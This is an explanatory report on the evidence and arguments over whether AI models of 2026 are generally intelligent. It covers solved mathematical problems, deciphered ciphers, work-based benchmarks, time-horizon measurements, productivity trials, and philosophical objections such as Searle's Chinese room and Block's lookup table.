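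The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated that it tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 letters and brackets, far more than any computer could store. It also doesn't speed up every hard problem. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Its importance is theoretical. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer work.

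### Historical ciphers

People also used AI in autumn 2026 to read old letters that nobody had been able to decipher. According to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped people crack most of the list since mid-September.

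A cipher resembles an open problem because a solution is hard to find but fairly easy to check. If each letter stands for another, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and nearly all of them decrypt the message to nonsense. Claude Shannon calculated in the 1940s that about 30 letters of English are usually enough to leave only one sensible reading. A cipher with hundreds of symbols for syllables and names needs much more text, and a short message may have several plausible readings, so a sensible reading is weaker evidence of a correct solution than a proof checked in Lean.

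The ciphers add to the evidence from mathematics because they require knowledge of old languages, spelling and events as well as logical search, and because people solved them with general-purpose models, at least one of which the public could use. But it is harder to tell how much the models contributed, since people chose the letters, guided the attempts and judged the results.

### Which steps the results support

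Astra did well on FrontierMath and also proved new theorems. Its score therefore reflected skill that carries over to new problems, even if some contamination raised it.

Solved open problems are also strong evidence of an ability if it is defined narrowly, as something like "proving precisely stated theorems". The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems, even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is very hard to compute. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", so it did more than rearrange familiar arguments. But mathematicians also need to explain their ideas and decide which questions are worth asking. According to Aaronson, Moshkovitz found the paper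 so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Washington Post (2026) in June that the models were weak at understanding why they were doing a piece of work, and that they "don't have broader agendas".

General ability is a much larger claim, and the examples are a poor sample for judging it. A problem is listed as solved only if someone can tell that the solution is right, so the list can't show how well a model handles work that is harder to check, like advising a patient or running a school. The October model was also unreleased, so outsiders could not try it on anything else.

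### A chess machine for proofs, or a by-product of general training?

The results can be read as another case of people mistaking a narrow skill for general intelligence, as they did with Deep Blue. At a conference in January 2025, the mathematician Lev Reyzin showed a slide with the line "Proofs are amenable to chess techniques" (reproduced in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered*, 2025). Like chess, formal proof has fixed rules and a definite way to win. A developer can train a model on its own computer-checked proofs, much as with ARC puzzles. No comparable method exists for teaching good judgement about people, so a model could become superhuman at proofs and remain mediocre at much else.

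OpenAI, by contrast, said that the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not from one trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei had similarly said that a 2025 model reached its level on olympiad problems "not via narrow, task-specific methodology", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. If these accounts are right, the theorems are a by-product of training that improves many kinds of reasoning, and we should expect progress outside mathematics too.

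Astra's other results fit the second reading better. Unlike Deep Blue, it has many other skills, such as deciphering letters, writing software and learning unfamiliar games. OpenAI's launch figures also show gains over GPT-5.6 Sol outside mathematics. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, the score rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. Astra's much higher score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 doesn't show that it is better at mathematics than at office work, because nobody has put the two tests on a common scale of difficulty.

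A model described as "general-purpose" may still have had a great deal of practice at mathematics, though. Most of the tasks at which Astra excels, including programming and games, also have results that a computer can check. Its training may therefore have produced skill that is much broader than skill at chess but strongest where results are easy to check. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with intensive practice at proofs and one without, and have experts compare them on work that can't be checked automatically. If the extra practice improved that work too, the new theorems would be much better evidence of general ability.

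In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson is impatient with people who find a new reason to discount every achievement. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have taken AI solutions to major mathematical problems as a sign that the wild predictions about AI were coming true. Those colleagues may have been wrong about what solving such problems requires, as earlier experts were about chess. But anyone who now dismisses these solutions as the product of a narrow skill should be able to name in advance a result that would change their mind.

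## Deployed systems: what gains in real work show

Results in paid work might change a sceptic's mind. A system that did most people's jobs better than they do would need many different abilities, and people could recognise it without first agreeing on what intelligence is. OpenAI's charter uses this idea to define AGI by performance at most economically valuable work, and so measures generality by usefulness. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company presented the model as operating browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as an office worker does.

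### The trouble with economic value

Economic value depends on markets and institutions as well as on what a system can do. Suppose a country spends $50 billion a year on bookkeeping and $50 billion on nursing, and a program learns to keep everyone's books at a hundredth of the old price. At the old prices, the program does half of this work by value. At the new prices, the country spends only $0.5 billion on bookkeeping, so the program's share falls to about 1%, even though its abilities haven't changed.

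Laws can also stop a program from replacing people, however good it is. For example, a program can't replace doctors at prescribing if every prescription needs a doctor's signature. This is less of a problem for the charter, whose test is whether systems outperform humans, regardless of whether anyone is allowed to buy them. But which work counts, and how much, still depends on prices. Childcare, for instance, counts as economically valuable work when someone is paid to do it, but not when parents look after their own child.

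One way around the difficulty is to fix a list of paid tasks in advance and count how many a system can do. Several benchmarks are now designed to do this.

### Tests made from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, from nursing to property management, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and the product that a professional delivered, such as a spreadsheet, a legal brief or a set of slides. Other members of the same occupation compare the professional's product with a model's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or declare a tie.

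In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). That is impressive breadth for a single model, but even at the 83.0% rate, a manager who receives 100 such products has to check all of them to find the 17 or so that are worse than a professional's. The tasks also come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model usually delivers only once, with no client changing the brief.

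The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gave a very different picture of models from the same period. Its 240 projects are paid jobs that freelancers had already completed in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The freelancers took about 29 hours per project on average. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system, an agent called Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

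The projects were much longer than GDPval's tasks, and many required specialised software for drawings, video or 3D models, which AI systems of the time handled badly. Systems have since become better at some of this. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2.5% is therefore a poor guide to what systems can do now. But the contrast between the two tests still matters, because both were meant to sample economically valuable work and their results supported opposite conclusions about whether AI was close to doing most of it.

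### METR's time horizon

METR, the independent evaluator, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes an average of the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
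3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time t. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

4. METR reads off h, the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. This is the agent's time horizon.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If β were 1, it would succeed at about 82% of tasks that take people half an hour and 22% of tasks that take them eight hours. Its 80% horizon would be 34 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

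A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and the agent is usually several times faster when it succeeds. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's estimates in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon thirteen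 months earlier, although METR changed the set of tasks in between.

The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. METR's early 2026 version of the test had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on this version, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The November update added longer tasks, which helps, but many of their human times are also estimates.

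Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes recent progress more impressive, because newer models have extended their horizons in the range where longer tasks are harder.

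### Work that a computer cannot mark

METR's original tasks have clear goals, and a program can check the results. Its November update also included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's rating of the best designs still rose in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", so models seem to be gaining judgement too, from a lower starting point.

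OpenAI similarly found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at 80% reliability, benchmarks would predict time horizons 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times longer than Google's.

Those ratios are probably less precise than they look. Naam converted the models' scores on a general index into an expected METR horizon, rather than comparing the same models on METR's tasks and on office work, so any error in the conversion carries into the ratio. Employees may also hand over an unusual mix of tasks, such as the ones they are stuck on. Still, these errors would have to be very large to account for a 33-fold gap.

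In programming, the company Cognition has tried to build the missing judgement into a benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, launched in October 2026. It grades a model's changes to a program on whether the program's maintainers would merge them, meaning accept them into the official version. A maintainer may reject code that works because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions, problems that the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified could not detect. FrontierCode is therefore a better measure of useful programming than passing tests alone. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November. At that level, maintainers would still have to review all of the model's changes and would reject about half.

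### Randomised trials

Benchmarks test an AI system alone, but employers usually care about what people achieve with it. A randomised trial can measure that directly by randomly assigning which people may use AI, or which tasks they may use it for.

METR ran such a trial in early 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues reported that July in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

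The result is out of date because the tools have changed enormously. It still gives reason to distrust users' impressions, which were wrong even about the direction of the effect. It also shows that benchmark scores can fail to predict benefits for experts. The models were good at self-contained programming problems, but these programmers knew their projects thoroughly and spent time checking and correcting suggestions from a tool that lacked that knowledge.

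METR started a larger trial later in 2025. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR said the trial had become hard to run because some programmers refused to work without AI half the time, and others held back tasks they wanted AI for. The remaining tasks were probably the ones where AI helped least, so the true saving was probably larger. The refusals show that these programmers value AI, but they also make it harder to measure how much AI is worth to them.

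Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a series of practical biology tasks in a laboratory. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The models of the time scored well on written biology tests, but 5.2% of the novices with access to them completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not significant.

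Only about four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People with language models did slightly better on four of the five tasks, although none of those differences was significant either. The study is fairly good evidence that, in the summer of 2025, models with high scores on written questions did not make novices competent in the laboratory. It can't show whether the models lacked practical knowledge or the novices didn't know what to ask, and it doesn't cover the much stronger models of late 2026.

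### What firms report

Surveys cover far more workplaces than any trial. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

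Profit is a bad measure of what a tool can do, so the flat 37% is weak evidence that the steep rise in benchmark scores over the same period was meaningless. If two rival accountancy firms both use AI to cut their costs by a fifth, competition may force them to cut their fees by the same amount. Their clients gain, and neither firm's profit changes. The figure also counts companies that report any effect at all, so it wouldn't rise if those companies started to benefit ten times as much.

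In adoption figures, a firm that uses AI to summarise meetings counts as much as one that uses it to do all its accounting. The figures therefore show that AI is useful for something in many industries, but not how much of the work it could do.

### Why benchmark gains and workplace gains come apart

Many jobs start without a clear goal. A client asks for "something more modern" and recognises it only on seeing it. METR notes that most jobs involve other people and have standards of success that no program can score, and that its agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. Trouble with unclear goals is partly a weakness of the models, since a good designer finds out what a vague client wants, but human designers also fail when the client doesn't know.

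Missing context, too, can be a problem with the organisation or with the model. METR compares the people who attempt its two-hour tasks to new employees or freelancers, because they come to each task with little background. An experienced employee might need much less time and know why last year's solution failed. A firm may never have written such knowledge down, or may not let the model see its files. But even a model that can read everything might have to start afresh each week because it can't retain what it has learned.

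Reliability over long tasks depends mostly on the model. Suppose a job has 50 independent steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets 95% of steps right finishes about 8% of such jobs (0.95⁵⁰). At 99% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. The rise from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a benchmark of single steps, but it turns a tool that needs constant supervision into one that mostly doesn't. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes does better than this calculation suggests, and a firm can add its own checks.

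Slow adoption reflects how organisations work. Firms have to buy systems, train staff, decide who is responsible for errors and reorganise work designed for people. Even a model that could do a job perfectly on release would take years to reach most of the workplaces that could use it.

One way to separate the two kinds of obstacle is to give a capable new employee the same instructions, files and permissions as the model. If the employee fails too, the obstacle is in the organisation. If the employee learns the job within a month and the model doesn't, the model lacks something that a general intelligence should have. None of the surveys includes this comparison, so low reported profits are weak evidence against general ability.

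### Do economic benchmarks measure something of their own?

If benchmarks made from paid work repeat what academic ones measure, they add little evidence about usefulness. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used two methods to check whether they do, and got conflicting answers. The data came from a public leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of them economic: GDPval, a test of doing computer work through typed commands, and two tests of agents that deal with customers. Only 96 model versions had scores on all 12.

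The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own, separate from the general factor that runs through most benchmark scores. Zhu kept only factors stronger than random data of the same size would produce. A factor's strength is its eigenvalue, which is roughly the number of benchmarks' worth of variation it describes. The second factor's eigenvalue was 0.91, below the required 1.57. Only the general factor remained, so by this test the economic benchmarks measure nothing distinct from it.

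For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A model's average on those 11 accounted for about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors extracted from the same benchmarks accounted for about 81%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, so a single number seems to leave out information that helps predict economic scores.

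Whatever the three factors add may have little to do with economics, because they also improved predictions for most of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The advantage also depends on the statistical method. It reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, though these predicted less accurately overall. The two tests can give different results without either being wrong, because with only 96 model versions a second factor has to be fairly strong to pass the first test, while a small gain in accuracy is enough to pass the second.

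The 77% matters more to the question of general intelligence than the disagreement does. Models that do well on exams and puzzles mostly also do well on simulated office work, so progress on the two has gone together. By contrast, Roig (2025) reports in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* that standard rankings poorly predict performance on business data tasks. But Roig works for the company that built the test, and the 35 model configurations were mostly small and are now old. A more serious limit is that both studies compare benchmarks with other benchmarks. Zhu accepts that this leaves open whether the scores predict independently assessed professional work.

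### Why separate results do not simply combine

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported inferences don't automatically make a well-supported chain, so a developer can't necessarily close that gap by combining studies. For example, one study might show that a model does well on legal questions, and another that lawyers catch the mistakes in its drafts. Even together, the two studies might not show that the model can safely do legal work.

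Sometimes separate studies are each accurate but leave part of a system untested. In one study in Reynolds's example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts. In the other, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts by a product that searches for its own texts. Suppose that the product's search misses a decisive case in 20% of requests, leaving a fifth of the finished memos seriously wrong. Neither study would detect the problem, because the first supplied the texts and the second counted only invented citations.

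Magesh and colleagues (2025), whose study Reynolds cites, found hallucinations (invented or false claims) in more than 17% of queries to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Companies had advertised such tools as free of hallucinations because the tools looked up their answers in trusted databases.

Even when studies cover the same systems and tasks, combining their results can mislead. Suppose system A has the higher benchmark score and makes 10 mistakes per 100 drafts, while system B makes 40. Lawyers reviewing 100 drafts from each system catch 45 of the 50 mistakes, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems suggests that one mistake will remain in A's drafts and four in B's. But A's mistakes may be subtle omissions, of which the lawyers catch only half, while B's are obvious fabrications that they always catch. Five mistakes then remain in A's drafts and none in B's,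 so the system with the better score produces the worse finished work. An accurate estimate requires a separate catch rate for each system, but the study reported only the combined rate.

Reynolds recommends that a law firm test the complete process on its own requests. Good results could justify using the product for those requests, but they would not show that the model has any general legal ability. The firm would be relying on its own test instead of the inference from the benchmark, and the test would not confirm that inference.

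The same reasoning applies to AGI. High scores in law, mathematics and programming could mean that a model has general ability, or that it does well on short, clearly specified tasks of the kinds it has practised. Adding a fourth subject in the same format doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Testing it on long projects, vague requests and unfamiliar workplaces would, because the two explanations predict different results there. Reynolds allows that evidence can accumulate across studies, as long as each one starts from the systems, tasks and conditions where the last one ended.

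### Useful but narrow, general but unprofitable

A model's usefulness in real work is strong evidence that it can handle new cases, because customers bring documents, bugs and complaints every day that its developers could not have trained it on. Usefulness is also good evidence of a specific ability, provided that the ability is defined no more broadly than the work. If maintainers keep accepting a model's code, the model can write acceptable code for projects like theirs, but it may still be unable to decide what software a company needs.

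A useful product can easily be narrow. A program that detects stolen credit cards may save banks billions and be unable to do anything else, so revenue from one product is almost no evidence of general ability. Success in many unrelated jobs is much stronger evidence, especially if a single system does them all without separate preparation for each. GDPval comes closest to this among the tests of paid work, and the steep rise in its scores is evidence of broader ability. METR's time horizons show that models can also sustain longer pieces of work, though mainly in computing. Neither test requires a model to learn a job over months, as an employee does.

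A general system can also fail commercially. A machine that could learn any job as quickly as an average adult but cost $1,000 an hour to run would be generally intelligent by most definitions, but hardly anyone would pay to use it. It might not even count as AGI under the charter's definition, because an average learner doesn't outperform the professionals who already do the work. If engineers cut its running cost to a dollar an hour, it would transform the economy without becoming any more intelligent.

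## Arguments over whether the behaviour amounts to full intelligence

Two people can agree about everything a language model has done, in tests and at work, and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. One may think that having so many abilities in a single system is general intelligence, while the other may think the model lacks something the tests don't detect. Philosophers argued about this long before language models existed, and the dispute returned in 2026, first in *Nature* and then in reactions to OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra.

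### Generality without training for each task

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the chatbots of the time were already general rather than narrow AI. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers had in mind, and much of the work of building one is preparing data for those tasks. A general system can attempt tasks its designers never thought of. Language models can do this because a user can describe a new task in words, perhaps with a few examples, and the model attempts it without further training. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for opposites with the same number of letters. One correct answer is "give" and "take".

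Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that frequent mistakes don't count against generality. They compare the models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but, unlike its predecessors, could be programmed for many kinds of calculation. They also don't rely on exam results, because developers often tune a model to the exact types of question in an exam, so passing a law exam doesn't qualify a model to be a lawyer.

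Agüera y Arcas has since tried to explain why training on text should have such broad effects. To predict the next word of any text, a model needs some knowledge of what the text is about. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People are different in this respect, since some who lose language after brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics.

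The weakest part of the 2023 argument is the claim that the tasks were new. The training text covers almost every topic and surely includes many word puzzles much like the one about equiantonyms. Later evidence from unfamiliar games and newly proved theorems is better evidence of generality, so the argument is stronger now than when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made it. But they claimed competence only at information tasks that people can pose and answer in language, and where success can be measured. That excludes making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and most work that nobody knows how to grade.

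### Inferring intelligence as we do with people

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article that *Nature* published in February, start instead from how we judge one another. Their argument has four steps:

1. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge their intelligence by what they say and do.
2. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates until general intelligence is the best explanation for all of it.
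3. Language models have produced the same kinds of evidence, and more of it than we demand of any individual person.
4. We should therefore draw the same conclusion about them.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes an argument that starts from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Under this definition, a system doesn't have to be perfect, know everything or think as humans do, because no person is perfect or knows everything and the human brain is only one way to build a mind.

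Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, San Diego, where all four researchers work, describes three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the researchers don't require because so few people achieve it. In February they placed the leading models at the second level. Mathematical proofs from the following autumn give AI systems some claim to the third.

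For the first level, the main evidence is a Turing test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran at the same university. In the version they reported in March 2025, each judge exchanged typed messages for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, then decided which was the person. Judges would choose a machine indistinguishable from people half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23% of its games, which shows that they weren't just guessing.

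*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier test in which each judge had only one partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable with the newer study's, because judges in the earlier test could call any partner human, while the newer design makes them choose between partners. According to UC San Diego, the published version of the newer study also includes 15-minute conversations, so the models' success doesn't depend entirely on very short chats.

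GPT-4.5 reached 73% only when it was told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang; without those instructions, it reached 36%. The instructions didn't make the model more intelligent, so much of its success came from a convincing manner. Jones and Bergen had already found in 2024 that style and social and emotional cues mattered more to judges than intelligence in the traditional sense. The 73% is therefore strong evidence of humanlike conversation but weak evidence of general ability, and Chen and colleagues' case depends mostly on their second level.

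People who argue that language models are intelligent have replies to several common objections. One objection is that models don't set their own goals. They reply that an oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models also need far more data than a child does, but they argue that slow learning doesn't make the resulting ability any less real, since a chess master who took ten years to learn can play as well as one who took a single year.

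Readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, found some of these answers too hasty. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require the ability to form new goals in new situations. The oracle example rules this out without argument. Daniel Story pointed out that if the definition covers almost everything people do with their minds, it should include controlling a body. The chess example also depends on how intelligence is defined. The two masters play equally well, but if intelligence is efficient learning, as François Chollet holds, the one who needed only a year is more intelligent.

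### Objections that better tests could answer

In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks described a common mistake about AI, which he called confusing performance with competence. When we see a machine do one thing well, we credit it with everything a person would need to know to do it, as early admirers of Deep Blue did. For example, if someone tells us that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume that the speaker also knows what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one and whether it is good to eat. An image-labelling program of the time could produce the same caption without any of this knowledge.

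A tester can check for competence by asking the further questions, and today's language models can answer the ones about frisbees. But they may have similar gaps elsewhere. Psychologists test children with stories in which Sally hides a marble and leaves the room, and Anne moves it. The child has to say where Sally will look. Language models pass such tests, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this kind of behaviour is often brittle, so that small changes cause a model to make mistakes. A model may also describe the right response to a situation but do something else when it acts as an agent. Testing newer models on more varied stories, and checking what they do as well as what they write, would show whether they still have these weaknesses.

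Other critics object to relying on behaviour at all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* and set out their case at greater length online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons succeeded with pictures they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

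Their evidence about language models comes from a study that asked people and models to judge the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This is a good reason to doubt that the models judged as people do. Because the difference is in behaviour, it is a stronger argument for improving tests than for giving up on them. A test that penalised unjustified confidence would have detected the problem, and a later model could do well on it.

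Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount the mathematical problems that AI had solved by early 2026, arguing that the solutions mostly recombined existing techniques. This part of their reply is now less convincing, because the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October relied on a construction that a specialist in the problem called completely new.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, accused researchers of a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal, so that every improvement brings the goal closer. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Each branch does bring the monkey slightly closer to the Moon, so scores on a benchmark that measured height would keep rising until the monkey reached the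 top of the tree.

Rising scores alone can't refute Dreyfus, but some may still reflect progress toward general intelligence. One way to tell is to list the abilities that general intelligence requires and check whether all of them are improving. On the ten-ability scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 scored far higher than GPT-4 overall but was no better at storing new long-term memories. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that higher scores can't show that a system meets requirements the benchmarks don't assess. If later models start to score well on the missing abilities, Dreyfus's objection will be much weaker.

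### Objections that no score could answer

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, begins where a test would end, with perfect answers. The person in the room knows no Chinese and follows an English rule book to answer slips of paper covered in Chinese symbols. If the same person receives questions in English, the replies are just as good, but now the person understands them. Searle later set out the argument in these steps:

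1. A computer program works only by manipulating symbols according to formal rules, without using their meanings.
2. A mind has thoughts that mean something.
3. Manipulating symbols by formal rules isn't enough to produce meaning.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough to produce a mind.

The Chinese room is meant to establish the third step. The best-known objection to that step is the systems reply, according to which the person in the room is only one component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of person, rules and paper may understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and would then be the whole system but still not know what any of the symbols meant.

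But this answer assumes that people would notice any understanding their activity produced. Someone who carried out billions of memorised rules might be running a second mind without access to its thoughts. English speakers understand English even though none of their neurons does. The dispute therefore depends on what understanding is. At the other extreme from Searle, Agüera y Arcas regards intelligence as prediction, whatever the predicting system is made of. On this view, language models are "the real thing", in the words of MIT's Poggio Lab.

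Searle also anticipated the argument from fairness that Chen and colleagues make. Critics told him in 1980 that we know only from their behaviour that other people understand, so we should treat computers the same way. He replied that the question was what we attribute to others when we say they have minds, not how we know that they have them.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass a typed Turing test by looking up its answers. Its programmers first list every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whenever the judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with everything typed so far and sends the next line. Every reply is sensible, but Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

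Nobody could build Block's lookup table. If a judge could make any of 1,000 remarks at each turn, a 30-turn conversation would require 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The example still refutes the claim that intelligence simply means producing the right behaviour, because that requires only that an unintelligent machine could produce the behaviour in principle. But Chen and colleagues infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour. Block's example doesn't undermine that inference, because a table too large to build can't explain how an actual model behaves.

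The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised the lookup table in the Daily Nous discussion, also objected to the inference itself. He argued that when we judge people, we already know that they have human brains much like our own, which is relevant evidence. Similarly, a glance is usually enough to tell us that the fruit in a shop grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been making imitation fruit.

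A calculation shows how much this background knowledge matters. Suppose an intelligent system is 20 times as likely to pass a certain test as an unintelligent one. If we begin 99% sure that a person is intelligent, a pass makes us almost certain. If we begin only 1% sure that a machine is, a pass raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, or a probability of about 17%. A second pass on an independent test of the same quality raises it to 80%, and a third to 99%. Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can justify different conclusions about people and machines. But unless we start out certain that machines lack intelligence, enough varied evidence should change our minds. The evidence must be independent, however, because the second and third passes add little if practice at short, clearly specified tasks explains all three.

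Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes. We don't fully know how human minds work, so we can only explain people's behaviour by their intelligence. We do know how language models work, because people built them to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci considers this enough to explain what the models do. To establish general intelligence, Vannacci would require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

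That requirement seems impossible to meet. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of cells and chemicals, people would fail it too, but we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. An explanation of how a system works at one level doesn't rule out understanding at another. "It predicts text" is also a very incomplete explanation, because it doesn't show how a model finds a proof. Leon Bergen, who wrote the *Nature* comment with three others, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

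People can't clearly see how their own minds work, either. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that people explain an answer by giving reasons, not by reporting what their neurons did, and that a language model's explanation is similar. This weakens the contrast between people and models, but doesn't show that they are alike in other ways. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position. It credits the models with substantial "functional understanding" in limited areas, because they generalise systematically and reason in several steps, but not with the kind that comes from a body, continuous learning and lasting inner states.

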